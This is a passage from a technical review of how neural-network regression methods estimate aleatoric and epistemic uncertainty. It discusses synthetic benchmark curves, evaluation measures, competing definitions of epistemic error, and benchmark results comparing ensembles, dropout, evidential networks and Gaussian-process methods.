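*Probabilistic Backpropagation for Scalable Learning of Bayesian Neural Networks* (2015) uses the cubic with 20 training inputs. Amini and colleagues kept the training range of −4 to 4 and tested from −6 to 6, so the epistemic uncertainty should widen beyond ±4. The problem also shows when error in the fitted curve inflates the noise estimate, because the noise is small next to a curve that runs from −64 to 64. An error of 3 in the fitted curve, about 2% of that range, would double the estimated variance. The 2015 paper writes the noise as N(0, 9) and Amini and colleagues write N(0, 3), presumably giving the standard deviation, so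 a comparison could mistakenly use a target variance of 3 instead of 9.

In the version by Choi and colleagues, the noise lies only between −2 and 2, and they look for epistemic uncertainty only beyond ±4, so the two kinds never occur at the same input. This makes the plot easy to read, but a method can pass the test without separating them. In their plot, a single estimated standard deviation represents noise in the middle and epistemic uncertainty outside.

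Detlefsen, Jørgensen and Hauberg introduced the growing sine in a 2019 paper. Seitzer and colleagues tested their loss on it, and Chen and Yu's synthetic process, described earlier, has the same formula. The problem tests whether a variance head can follow noise whose variance rises a hundredfold across the training range. *Variational Variance* (2020) uses a standard deviation of 0.3(1 + x) instead, which doubles the variance at x = 1. It also reports that earlier code for this problem left out the factor ½ before the logarithm in the Gaussian loss. Without that factor, the best variance for a squared error of e² is e²/2, so the network would learn half the true noise variance. Correcting the code significantly improved the noise estimates.

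*Variational Variance* tests from x = −4 to 14 and treats overestimating the noise outside the training range as desirable. But the true noise at x = 14 has a definite value, so an estimate above it is wrong, even though a wide forecast is prudent there and the extra width may make up for missing epistemic uncertainty.

*Estimating Regression Predictive Distributions with Sample Networks* (2022) adds a version with two branches, in which each outcome falls near either cos x − 5 or x + 5. At x = 5 the branches are at −4.7 and 10. If both are equally likely, the conditional mean is 2.6 and the noise variance is about 56. A network could get both numbers right and still forecast a single bell curve centred where almost no outcomes fall.

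Jiménez and colleagues use the uneven sine, a problem where the curve is hard to fit in one region and the noise is high in another. Between 0 and 0.4 the curve completes more than seven oscillations and the noise variance stays below 0.03, but only about 18% of the training inputs fall there. Above 0.4 the curve is simple and the noise variance rises to 1. A method that splits the variance correctly should report mostly epistemic uncertainty below 0.4 and mostly noise above it. A high noise estimate below 0.4 is a sign of error in the fitted curve.

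The sine with gaps, from *Resource-Efficient and Robust Inference of Deep and Bayesian Neural Networks* (2025), alternates between dense regions with little noise, regions with half as many cases and more noise, and regions with no data. The paper's plots compare the noise estimate with the true noise, but compare the epistemic estimate only with the sparsity of the training data, since no explicit epistemic truth exists. Sparsity is a crude substitute because epistemic variance also depends on the noise. For a local average, it is the noise variance divided by the number of nearby cases. The noisier regions have half the cases and 25 times the noise variance, so their epistemic variance should be 50 times as large, while sparsity alone would suggest it is only twice as large.

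For the line, *DeepUQ* (Nevin, Ćiprijanović and Nord, 2024) adds noise to either the outcome or the input. Input noise with standard deviation σₓ produces outcome noise with standard deviation |m|σₓ, where m is the slope, so the correct aleatoric uncertainty is still known. With 90,000 training cases, the exact epistemic uncertainty is negligible, so nearly all the uncertainty a method reports should come from noise.

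Wizgall and colleagues get closer to real problems by keeping the inputs of 13 public data sets, with 4 to 21 inputs each, and replacing only the outcomes. For each problem they:

- draw a true curve at random from a known prior, which is a Gaussian process, a sum of 200 regression trees or a small neural network;
- add Gaussian noise whose variance is constant, rises smoothly, has two humps or jumps;
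- compute the posterior over curves, given the training cases, from the same prior and the true noise.

The reference posterior is the exact posterior under the process that generated the data. It has a formula for the Gaussian process prior and is sampled for the other two priors. Its central 90% intervals should contain the true curve 90% of the time, and when checked, they did so to within 0.2 percentage points for all three priors.

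A fixed curve such as x³ has no reference posterior in this sense, because nobody drew it from a prior. The 2015 paper on the cubic used 30,000 Hamiltonian Monte Carlo samples as its ground truth, but those samples approximate the posterior of one network with one prior. Comparing them with the output of a method that needs less computation tests how closely that method approximates the network's posterior, not how uncertain a forecaster should be about x³.

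### Measures of the two estimates

When the true curve is known, the error of the mean is the average of (m(x) − f(x))², which compares the prediction with the curve instead of with noisy outcomes. The error of the noise estimate is the average gap between the predicted variance and σ²(x), but how the gap is measured matters when the noise varies a lot. In the growing sine, predicting 0.18 instead of 0.09 at x = 0 is twice the true variance but gives a squared error of only 0.008, while predicting 10 instead of 9.09 at x = 10 is about 10% too high and gives a squared error of 0.83. Comparing the logarithms of the variances would give more weight to the larger relative mistake.

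Nevin and colleagues call a noise estimate calibrated if the true value lies within one standard deviation of the predicted values, with the standard deviation taken across the test cases. Erratic estimates therefore pass more easily. If the true value is 0.1, predictions of 0.13 ± 0.04 pass, while predictions of 0.102 ± 0.001 fail even though they are closer to it.

Interval coverage is the share of outcomes inside a forecast interval. Staber and Da Veiga (2022), in *Benchmarking Bayesian neural networks and evaluation metrics for regression tasks*, distinguish three versions:

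- for one training set, averaged over test cases;
- averaged over test cases and over many training sets;
- at one fixed input, averaged over many training sets.

Only coverage measured separately at each input would reveal a 95% interval that contains 100% of the outcomes on one half of the input range and 90% on the other. Measuring it requires repeated training sets, which are easy to generate for synthetic problems. Staber and Da Veiga generated 500 for each problem. Intervals can have high coverage just because they are very wide, so most comparisons also report their width.

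A proper score grades the whole forecast. Fishkov, Kotelevskii and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Regression Using Proper Scoring Rules*, divide its expected value into two parts:

total risk = Bayes risk + excess risk.

The Bayes risk is the expected score of the true distribution, and the excess risk is how much worse the forecast does. Not every proper score notices a wrong spread. Suppose the outcome is Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1, and a forecast has the right mean but a variance of 4:

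| Expected score (lower is better) | True distribution | Forecast with variance 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Squared error | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Continuous ranked probability score | 0.56 | 0.66 |
| Negative log-likelihood | 1.42 | 1.74 |

The squared error uses only the forecast mean, so it gives no reason to prefer the true variance.

Rank correlation, usually Spearman's, measures how similarly two quantities order the inputs. It is 1 if the orders are identical and about 0 if they are unrelated. An estimate that is ten times too large everywhere still gets 1. Rank correlation can't evaluate noise estimates when the true noise is constant, as in the cubic, because the true noise then doesn't order the inputs.

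Some researchers also compute the rank correlation between a method's epistemic and aleatoric estimates, and take a high value as a sign that the method has failed to separate the two. Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty*, object that the true quantities can also be correlated. The exact formulas support this objection, because the epistemic variance of a local average is proportional to the noise variance. Wizgall and colleagues therefore subtract the correlation between the true quantities from the correlation between the estimates, and call the difference excess entanglement.

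### Two models with the same total

As with evidential regression, test outcomes can confirm the total variance but not how it is split between noise and epistemic variance. Suppose that at some input the true noise variance is 1 and the fitted curve's expected squared error against the true function is 3. Models A and B make the same prediction there, but A reports a noise variance of 1 and an epistemic variance of 3, while B reports 3 and 1. Both totals are 4, which is correct, and if both forecasts are Gaussian, their coverage and proper scores are identical.

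Only the known noise variance shows that model B is wrong. If ten times as many cases would divide the epistemic variance by ten, model A's total variance would fall from 4 to 1.3 and model B's from 4 to 3.1. Because of this mistake, a user of model B might decide that the extra data is not worth collecting.

The same problem affects the choice of settings. Wizgall and colleagues tried 30 settings for each method and kept the one with the best log-likelihood on held-out training cases, calculated from the total variance. They point out that this procedure does not favor settings that split the variance correctly into epistemic and aleatoric parts.

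### Three targets for the epistemic part

Let a be the prediction at some input and f the true height of the curve there. Let M and V be the mean and variance of the curve's height under the reference posterior. Three quantities compete to be the correct epistemic uncertainty:

- posterior spread: V;
- excess risk: (a − f)², which is how much the prediction's expected squared error exceeds the noise variance;
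- posterior excess risk: V + (a − M)².

Posterior excess risk is the average of (a − h)² over heights h drawn from the reference posterior. It is the epistemic part of what Wizgall and colleagues call posterior risk, which also includes the noise. Writing a − h as (a − M) + (M − h) and squaring splits posterior excess risk into (a − M)², which they call the deployment gap, and the average of (M − h)². The cross term averages to zero because M is the posterior mean.

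Suppose the training data leave two equally likely heights for the curve, 3 and 5. The reference posterior then has mean 4 and variance 1. The true height is 5.

| Prediction | Posterior spread | Excess risk | Posterior excess risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The true height is 5, so a prediction of 5 has zero excess risk. But the data support 3 and 5 equally, and if the true height were 3, the squared error would be 4. The posterior excess risk of predicting 5 is the average of 0 and 4, which is 2. A prediction of 4 is off by 1 in either case, so its posterior excess risk is 1.

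Posterior spread measures the uncertainty that remains after seeing the data, and a prediction that lands near the truth by luck does not change it. It does not depend on the prediction at all, so both rows of the table get the same value, as would a prediction of 40. The risk of a small spread accompanying a bad prediction is greater in practice, because a method reports the spread of its own posterior instead of V. The two agree only if the method has the right prior and noise model and computes the posterior exactly. For example, the straight line fitted to a parabola earlier had a tiny epistemic estimate and a large error.

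Computing excess risk requires the true curve but no prior, and the result measures the loss a user suffers, including any bias. However, it can be zero at an input where epistemic uncertainty is very high. It is also noisy. If the reference posterior is Gaussian and the prediction equals its mean, the excess risk averages V, but at about a quarter of inputs it is less than a tenth of V. Ranking inputs by even a perfect estimate of V would therefore only loosely match ranking them by excess risk.

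Paplhám and colleagues accept this but still judge methods by the excess risk, which they call regret. They withhold the forecasts with the highest epistemic estimates, compute the average excess risk of the rest, and repeat this for every share of cases withheld. Their view is compatible in theory with the Bayesian one, because the posterior spread is the expected excess risk when the prediction equals M.

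Posterior excess risk includes both the error from missing data and the error from using the data badly. Its drawback is that it depends on the prior that generated the curve. A forecaster with good outside reasons for predicting 5 would still get 2, because the reference posterior does not include those reasons. It also differs between methods, since each makes its own prediction. Wizgall and colleagues intend it as a standard for testing estimates, not as a formula for producing them, and nobody can compute it on real data.

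Jiménez and colleagues instead average out the luck in the excess risk by repeating the experiment. They train 200 networks on the uneven sine, with 10 random starts on each of 20 training sets. The average excess risk over these repetitions is the squared bias plus the variance of the fitted curves. This method needs no prior over curves, but Wizgall and colleagues object that it averages over training sets the learner never saw.

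Jiménez and colleagues count bias as epistemic uncertainty, but Pasini, Arlotti and colleagues, in *Evaluation methodology for disentangled uncertainty quantification on regression models*, count it as aleatoric, because more data cannot remove an error caused by the model's assumptions. For the line through the parabola, with true noise variance 0.01, their aleatoric target would be 0.099, and the inflated noise estimate would be correct. This position is coherent if the modeller will never change the model. But a better model would remove the error, so calling bias aleatoric does not fit a definition of noise as what remains when the true curve is known. The label also fits poorly when the bias comes from a small training set or too little training.

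Many studies avoid the question by testing whether epistemic estimates can detect unfamiliar inputs. Paplhám and colleagues show that the best score for this task is the density of the unfamiliar inputs divided by the density of the training inputs. This ratio is unrelated to forecast error. In the earlier straight-line example, with half the cases at −1 and half at 1, epistemic variance is lowest at 0, where a good detector should flag inputs as unfamiliar because there are no training cases.

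### The three targets as the training set grows

Suppose that many more cases arrive in the example with the true height of 5, and the reference posterior now has mean 4.9 and variance 0.01. The table compares three predictions, the last from a model too rigid to follow the curve:

| Prediction | Posterior spread | Excess risk | Posterior excess risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.01 | 0 | 0.02 |
| 4.9 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
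| 4 | 0.01 | 1 | 0.82 |

The textbook expectation that epistemic uncertainty shrinks with more data is based on using posterior spread as the correct value. Under the conditions for posterior consistency given earlier, that spread falls to zero as the training set grows, whatever the method being tested predicts.

Excess risk falls to zero only if the fitted curve approaches the true one. Otherwise it levels off at the squared bias. At a single input it can also rise with N, for instance if the curve fitted to 100 cases happens to cross the true one at that input and the curve fitted to 200 does not. A plot against N should therefore average over inputs and training sets.

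Posterior excess risk approaches the excess risk as N grows, because V vanishes and M approaches f. With few cases, the two can differ greatly, as they did for the lucky prediction of 5. For the rigid model, an epistemic estimate that shrinks towards zero would match the posterior spread at every training size but leave out nearly all of the remaining error.

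## What tests on synthetic problems have found

The noise estimate is the easier of the two to test. In 2024, Nevin and colleagues added a known amount of noise to simple data and checked whether a deep ensemble of ten networks and an evidential network could recover it.

### Recovering a known amount of noise

One data set was the line described earlier. The other had 4,500 simulated galaxy images of 32 by 32 pixels, with the sum of the pixel values as the outcome. Outcomes in both data sets ranged from 0 to 2. The researchers added noise to either the outcomes or the inputs, at three levels that gave the outcome a noise standard deviation of 0.01, 0.05 or 0.1. This made 12 experiments per method.

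Both methods' estimates rose with the true noise. But the true value lay within one standard deviation of the estimates in only 7 of the 12 ensemble experiments and 2 of the 12 evidential ones. The evidential network mostly overestimated the lowest noise level and underestimated the other two. The ensemble slightly overestimated the lowest level on the line. An error of 0.0046 in the fitted curve, less than a quarter of a percent of the outcome's range, could explain this, because it is enough to raise the estimate from 0.010 to 0.011.

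Both methods did worst on the images with noisy pixels, but the target for those images is doubtful. If each pixel has independent noise with standard deviation s, the sum of all 1,024 pixels has an error of 32s, and Nevin and colleagues treat this as the true aleatoric uncertainty. But a network does not have to add up all the pixels. If a galaxy's light always fell evenly on the same 100 pixels, the network could ignore the other 924 and reduce the error to 10s, which would be the correct aleatoric uncertainty. The simulated galaxies differ only in size, brightness and orientation, so a good network can probably get the error below 32s, and an uncertainty estimate below 32s is not necessarily wrong.

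### Repeating the whole experiment

Testing the epistemic part takes more work. Jiménez and colleagues used the uneven sine, which oscillates quickly with little noise below x = 0.4 and is simple but noisy above it. They drew 20 training sets from the true process and trained ten networks on each, from different random starting weights. The law of total variance divides the variance of the 200 fitted curves at each input into two parts:

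total variance = average over training sets of the variance between starts + variance between training sets of the average curve.

Procedural uncertainty is the part of epistemic uncertainty that comes from the random starts, and data uncertainty is the part that comes from the choice of training set. Suppose there are two training sets and two starts. The networks trained on set A predict 4 and 6, and those trained on set B predict 7 and 9. The variance between starts is 1 for both sets, so the procedural part is 1. The average predictions are 5 and 8, so the data part is 2.25, and the total is 3.25. An ensemble has only one training set. If that set is A, its epistemic estimate is 1, which leaves out the data part.

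The experiment supported this reasoning. An ensemble of ten networks had lower variance than the 200 simulated curves, and the gap mostly closed when Jiménez and colleagues removed the data part from the comparison. The procedural part was larger than the data part at almost every input.

They also trained eight common methods on training sets of different sizes. The next table gives the epistemic variance of most of them, averaged over the test inputs and five runs:

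| Method | 100 cases | 500 cases |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated simulation | 0.041 | 0.013 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.007 | 0.004 |
| Bootstrap ensemble | 0.006 | 0.003 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.009 | 0.008 |
| Variational weights | 0.079 | 0.009 |
| Evidential network | 0.003 | 0.013 |
| Hamiltonian Monte Carlo | 2.131 | 0.378 |
| Laplace approximation | 4.211 | 0.487 |

With five times as many training cases, the simulated variance fell to about a third. The ensemble's estimate also fell, but more slowly. The dropout estimate hardly changed, as expected with a fixed dropout rate (here 0.2). The evidential estimate quadrupled, which fits the earlier finding that the data do not determine it.

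The averages suggest that the ensemble also missed some of the procedural part. If that part makes up more than half of the simulated variance at 100 cases, it is above 0.02, about three times the ensemble's estimate. The gap may come from differences in training length, since the simulated networks always trained for 500 epochs and the ensembles for 50, 250 or 500.

### The region where the curve is hard to fit

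The ensemble's worst errors were on the left, where the true noise is close to zero. It estimated high noise and little epistemic uncertainty there, and its noise estimate stayed too high as the training set grew from 50 to 500 cases. On the right, where the curve is simple, the noise estimate improved with more training data.

The left side of the curve is difficult to fit because about six of its oscillations lie below x = 0.1, where only about 3% of the training inputs fall (15 of 500). A network that cannot fit the oscillations draws a fairly flat line through their middle. The average squared distance between a sine wave and its midline is 0.5, so the variance head learns a noise variance of about 0.5 at inputs where the true value is at most 0.0001. All ten networks make the same error, so their predictions hardly differ.

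Jiménez and colleagues blame regularisation, meaning everything in training that keeps a network's curve smooth. Below x = 0.1, the shortage of cases probably matters just as much.

Across the input range, the ensemble's average curve deviated from the true one by 0.147 on average with 100 training cases and 0.100 with 500. The squared bias therefore averaged at least 0.022 and 0.010, since the mean of the squares is never smaller than the square of the mean. Both are more than twice the ensemble's epistemic estimate.

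### Lower bounds, and the bootstrap

Jiménez and colleagues advise users in safety-critical settings to treat epistemic estimates as lower bounds on reducible uncertainty. They also recommend using several methods together and checking for bias separately, with held-out data or expert knowledge. Held-out data may not be enough to detect bias. In the region of fast oscillations, the average squared error on held-out cases would be about 0.5, as the variance head predicts, so the forecasts would look well calibrated. Two outcomes at the same input would reveal the problem because they would be nearly identical.

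The advice to treat the estimates as lower bounds suits ensembles and dropout better than some Bayesian methods. In the averages Jiménez and colleagues report for 100 cases, the Laplace approximation gave a standard deviation of about 2.1 and Hamiltonian Monte Carlo about 1.5, for a curve that stays between −1 and 1. These are overestimates, and a user who took them for lower bounds would be misled. They also contradict the paper's statement that the estimates of all the methods fall systematically below the simulated variance.

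A bootstrap ensemble should capture some of the uncertainty due to limited data, since each network trains on a different sample of the cases. But here its average estimate was slightly below the ordinary ensemble's at both training sizes. Resampling can only reuse cases already in the training set, and if three cases cover six oscillations, no resample will show that the oscillations exist.

Jain and Bates (2025), in *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty*, are more optimistic about both kinds of ensemble. They study classification and give every training case a random weight, so that no network loses any case entirely. They prove that this bootstrap estimate approaches the correct Bayesian value as the training set grows, provided that the model family contains the truth. In their experiments, the random starts contributed more to the estimate than resampling the data did. Ordinary deep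 ensembles captured the part from the random starts, which would explain why they work as well as they do.

Both studies found that random starts account for most of the variance between networks. A test on real data gives an idea of how much of the variance an ensemble misses. Jiménez and colleagues divided records of 1.2 million New York taxi trips into 100 separate training sets and trained five networks on each to predict the logarithm of the trip's duration. The simulated variance averaged 0.0129, of which 0.0096 was procedural. A deep ensemble trained on 1% of the records estimated 0.0083, so its standard deviation was about 20% smaller than the simulated one.

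That error is modest, but it may be larger for other models. An ensemble of straight lines, for example, would miss all of the variance. Neither the ensemble's estimate nor the simulated variance includes bias.

### Seventeen methods on 312 tasks

A single curve with one input cannot show which methods work in general. The benchmark by Wizgall and colleagues has 312 tasks. It keeps the inputs of 13 public data sets and generates the outcomes from known curves and known noise. The tasks combine the 13 data sets with three families of curves, four patterns of noise and two ways of choosing the training inputs. In half of the tasks, the training cases cover the whole input range, and in the other half they leave out the outermost fifth. The researchers ran each task with ten random seeds.

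The study tested 17 methods, including Gaussian processes, ensembles of decision trees and neural networks, and measured the rank correlation between each uncertainty estimate and its true value. For the epistemic part, the true value was the posterior excess risk, which adds the prediction's own error to the posterior spread. Average correlations ranged from 0.16 to 0.69 for the epistemic part and were higher for the noise, at 0.42 to 0.86.

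Two methods scored best on both epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty. One was the variational latent Gaussian process, which uses one Gaussian process for the curve and another for the logarithm of the noise variance. The other was the spectral-normalised neural Gaussian process with an added variance head, which scored 0.65 on epistemic uncertainty. An evidential network and DEUP came last. DEUP trains a second network to predict the squared errors of the first and subtracts a constant noise level, so it cannot represent noise that varies with the input.

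All the methods' epistemic estimates matched the posterior spread more closely than the posterior excess risk, as expected, since the methods mostly measure disagreement between curves. The estimates matched the squared distance to the true curve poorly, but even a perfect estimate of epistemic uncertainty would do so.

The ranking of methods barely changed with the noise pattern or the choice of training inputs, but depended more on the family of true curves. Methods based on decision trees rose about four places when the true curve was a sum of trees, although the best and worst methods stayed the same.

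The comparison puts ensembles at a disadvantage. Wizgall and colleagues used ten networks per ensemble but 128 random masks for dropout, since extra masks need no extra training. They calculate that sampling error in the estimated variance limits the rank correlation to about 0.7 with ten values and 0.97 with 128, even if everything else is perfect.

The benchmark does not test how the estimates change with the amount of data, because each data set has a fixed number of training cases, between 336 and 4,771. The data sets also differ in their inputs, noise levels and underlying curves, so comparing small ones with large ones would not isolate the effect of size. The evidence on training size therefore still comes from smaller experiments such as the uneven sine and the wind-power simulations by Chen and Yu.

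### What spectral normalisation adds

Deep kernel learning resembles the spectral-normalised method in that it also places a Gaussian process on features learned by a network, but it scored only 0.38 on the epistemic part. An obvious suspect is spectral normalisation, the limit on stretching described earlier. Wizgall and colleagues added it to eight other neural network methods and tuned them again. As a control, they tuned the same networks with a strong penalty on large weights instead. The table shows the change in rank correlation with the posterior excess risk:

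| Method | Spectral normalisation | Strong weight penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Laplace approximation, last layer | +0.10 | +0.05 |
| Laplace approximation, Gaussian process prior | +0.11 | +0.05 |
| DEUP | +0.11 | +0.02 |
| Evidential network | +0.11 | +0.02 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | −0.01 | −0.02 |
| Bagging (networks trained on subsamples) | −0.03 | −0.04 |
| SWAG (weights sampled around the end of training) | −0.08 | −0.02 |

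The four methods that improved all compute their epistemic estimate from a single network's features, so feature collapse affects them directly. Ensembles, bagging and dropout use the disagreement between curves, which depends less on any one network's features.

To find out whether preserving distances caused the gains, the researchers compared how pairs of nearby inputs ranked by distance before and after passing through the network. Spectral normalisation raised the rank correlation between these distances by 0.21 on average, while the weight penalty raised it by only 0.01. For the two Laplace methods, the epistemic estimate improved more when the rank correlation rose more. DEUP and the evidential network showed no such relation. Spectral normalisation also cut the squared error of all four methods by more than half, so some of the gain may come from a better-fitting curve.

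Deeper networks preserved distances worse and generally improved more with the correction. The networks in the study had at most four residual blocks, so the effect could be larger in the much deeper networks used for images.

### Are the two estimates entangled?

Some researchers doubt that the usual formulas separate the two kinds of uncertainty at all. The best-known evidence comes from *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh, 2024), which compared 19 methods on image classification. Twelve of these methods produce a distribution over forecasts, and the entropy formula splits its total uncertainty into an aleatoric and an epistemic part. On ImageNet, which has photographs in 1,000 categories, the rank correlation between the two parts was between 0.78 and 0.99 for all twelve. On the smaller CIFAR-10, it was at least 0.88 for eleven of them. A user learns little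 from having both estimates if they rank the images almost identically.

Wizgall and colleagues reply that the true quantities are correlated too, for the reason given earlier. In their benchmark the rank correlation between the true noise and the posterior spread averaged 0.42. The next table gives the correlation between each method's two estimates and its excess entanglement, the amount by which that correlation exceeds the true one:

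| Method | Correlation of the estimates | Excess over posterior excess risk | Excess over posterior spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees with evidential outputs | 1.00 | +0.71 | +0.58 |
| Evidential network | 0.57 | +0.35 | +0.15 |
| SWAG | 0.57 | +0.34 | +0.15 |
| Variational latent Gaussian process | 0.51 | +0.21 | +0.09 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.50 | +0.24 | +0.08 |
| Spectral-normalised neural Gaussian process | 0.46 | +0.17 | +0.04 |
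| Deep ensemble | 0.36 | +0.10 | −0.07 |

Most of these methods aim to estimate the posterior spread, and the excess measured against it is small except for the boosted trees. The excess is larger when measured against the posterior excess risk, because a method's own prediction error is only weakly related to the noise.

A method can have low excess entanglement and still estimate uncertainty poorly. For example, a method that reported random numbers as its epistemic estimate would have a correlation near zero and an excess of −0.42. The ensemble's −0.07 could partly reflect sampling error, since it has only ten networks. The two leading methods in the benchmark both have more excess entanglement than the ensemble.

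The reply does not fully answer the original criticism. Mucsányi and colleagues had already allowed for some unavoidable correlation between the two kinds of uncertainty, which they estimated at no more than 0.45 from the disagreement between human annotators. That is close to the 0.42 in the regression benchmark. The two studies therefore roughly agree about the true correlation, but the methods they tested produced correlations above 0.78 in classification and mostly between 0.3 and 0.6 in regression.

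Part of this difference probably comes from the probability scale. For yes-or-no outcomes and large training sets, Jain and Bates show that the entropy-based epistemic part is approximately the variance of the predicted probability π divided by 2π(1 − π). As explained earlier, the variance of π is approximately the variance s² of the network's raw output times [π(1 − π)]². Together these give

epistemic part ≈ s² π(1 − π) / 2.

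If s² is the same for every image, the epistemic part is largest at π = 0.5 and falls towards zero as the prediction becomes more certain. The aleatoric part, the entropy of the outcome, does the same, so both parts rank the images identically even though the uncertainty in the network's raw output is the same for all of them. Regression does not convert raw outputs to probabilities in this way.

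Evidential methods have a different problem, which does affect regression. Their epistemic estimate is the noise estimate divided by ν, the number of virtual observations. If ν is nearly constant, the two estimates rank the inputs in the same order, which is apparently what happened with the boosted trees. The regulariser also ties the epistemic estimate to the noise. Even when the predicted mean is correct, the average absolute error is about 0.8 times the noise standard deviation, so the regulariser pushes ν down harder where the noise is larger, which raises the epistemic estimate at the noisiest inputs.

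The correlation between the two uncertainty estimates rose from 0.36 to 0.53 when the networks in an ensemble were changed to output the mean divided by the variance instead of the mean. Wizgall and colleagues suggest that this happened because the output must be multiplied by the variance to recover the mean. For example, if two networks agree on the variance but their outputs differ by 0.1, their means differ by 0.1 when the variance is 1 and by 0.4 when it is 4. This explanation is tentative, since the same change did not raise the correlation for dropout or SWAG.

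### Red wine and white wine

Wizgall and colleagues also checked whether detecting unfamiliar inputs is a good substitute for comparing epistemic estimates with the truth. They trained each method on white wines, described by 11 chemical measurements, and used its epistemic estimates to tell red wines from held-out white wines. The score is the probability that a randomly chosen red wine gets a higher estimate than a randomly chosen held-out white wine, so guessing scores 0.5.

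Most methods did well on this test, and the best scored about 0.98. A simple formula also scored about 0.98 by measuring only how far a wine's chemistry is from the training average, adjusted for the spread of each measurement and the correlations between them. The methods ranked in a similar order on the main benchmark, with an agreement of 0.89 on a scale where 1 means identical rankings and 0.5 means no relation.

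The researchers then removed the shortcut by selecting red and white wines that were equally far from the training data, which left an average of 134 of each colour. The red wines still had different combinations of measurements, such as less sulphur dioxide together with more acid. Agreement with the benchmark dropped to 0.64 when the benchmark used the posterior excess risk, 0.49 when it used the posterior spread and 0.53 when it used the squared distance to the true curve. The deep ensemble now detected red wine best, with a score of 0.67, while the two methods that led the benchmark scored 0.53 and 0.55.

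The ensemble correctly estimated higher uncertainty for red wines, which were not in the training data. When the true curve came from a Gaussian process, the true posterior variance was 1.36 times as high for the matched red wines as for the matched white ones. The ensemble's estimate was 1.49 times as high, and that of the variational latent Gaussian process was only 1.05 times as high. But the variational latent Gaussian process was better at ranking the white wines by uncertainty. After allowing for distance from the training data, its rank correlation with the true posterior variance was 0.90, compared with 0.37 for the ensemble. Choosing a method by its score at detecting red wine would therefore have favoured the ensemble, despite its much worse ranking of the white wines.

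This example uses one pair of data sets with few matched wines, so it does not show how common the problem is. The scores of two ideal references suggest that the methods tested are not the only cause of the mismatch. On the matched wines, the true posterior variance scored only 0.64, while a classifier trained on labelled examples of both colours scored 0.95. Most of the chemical differences between the wines therefore had little effect on how uncertain the outcome was, and even a perfect epistemic estimate would have detected red wine poorly.
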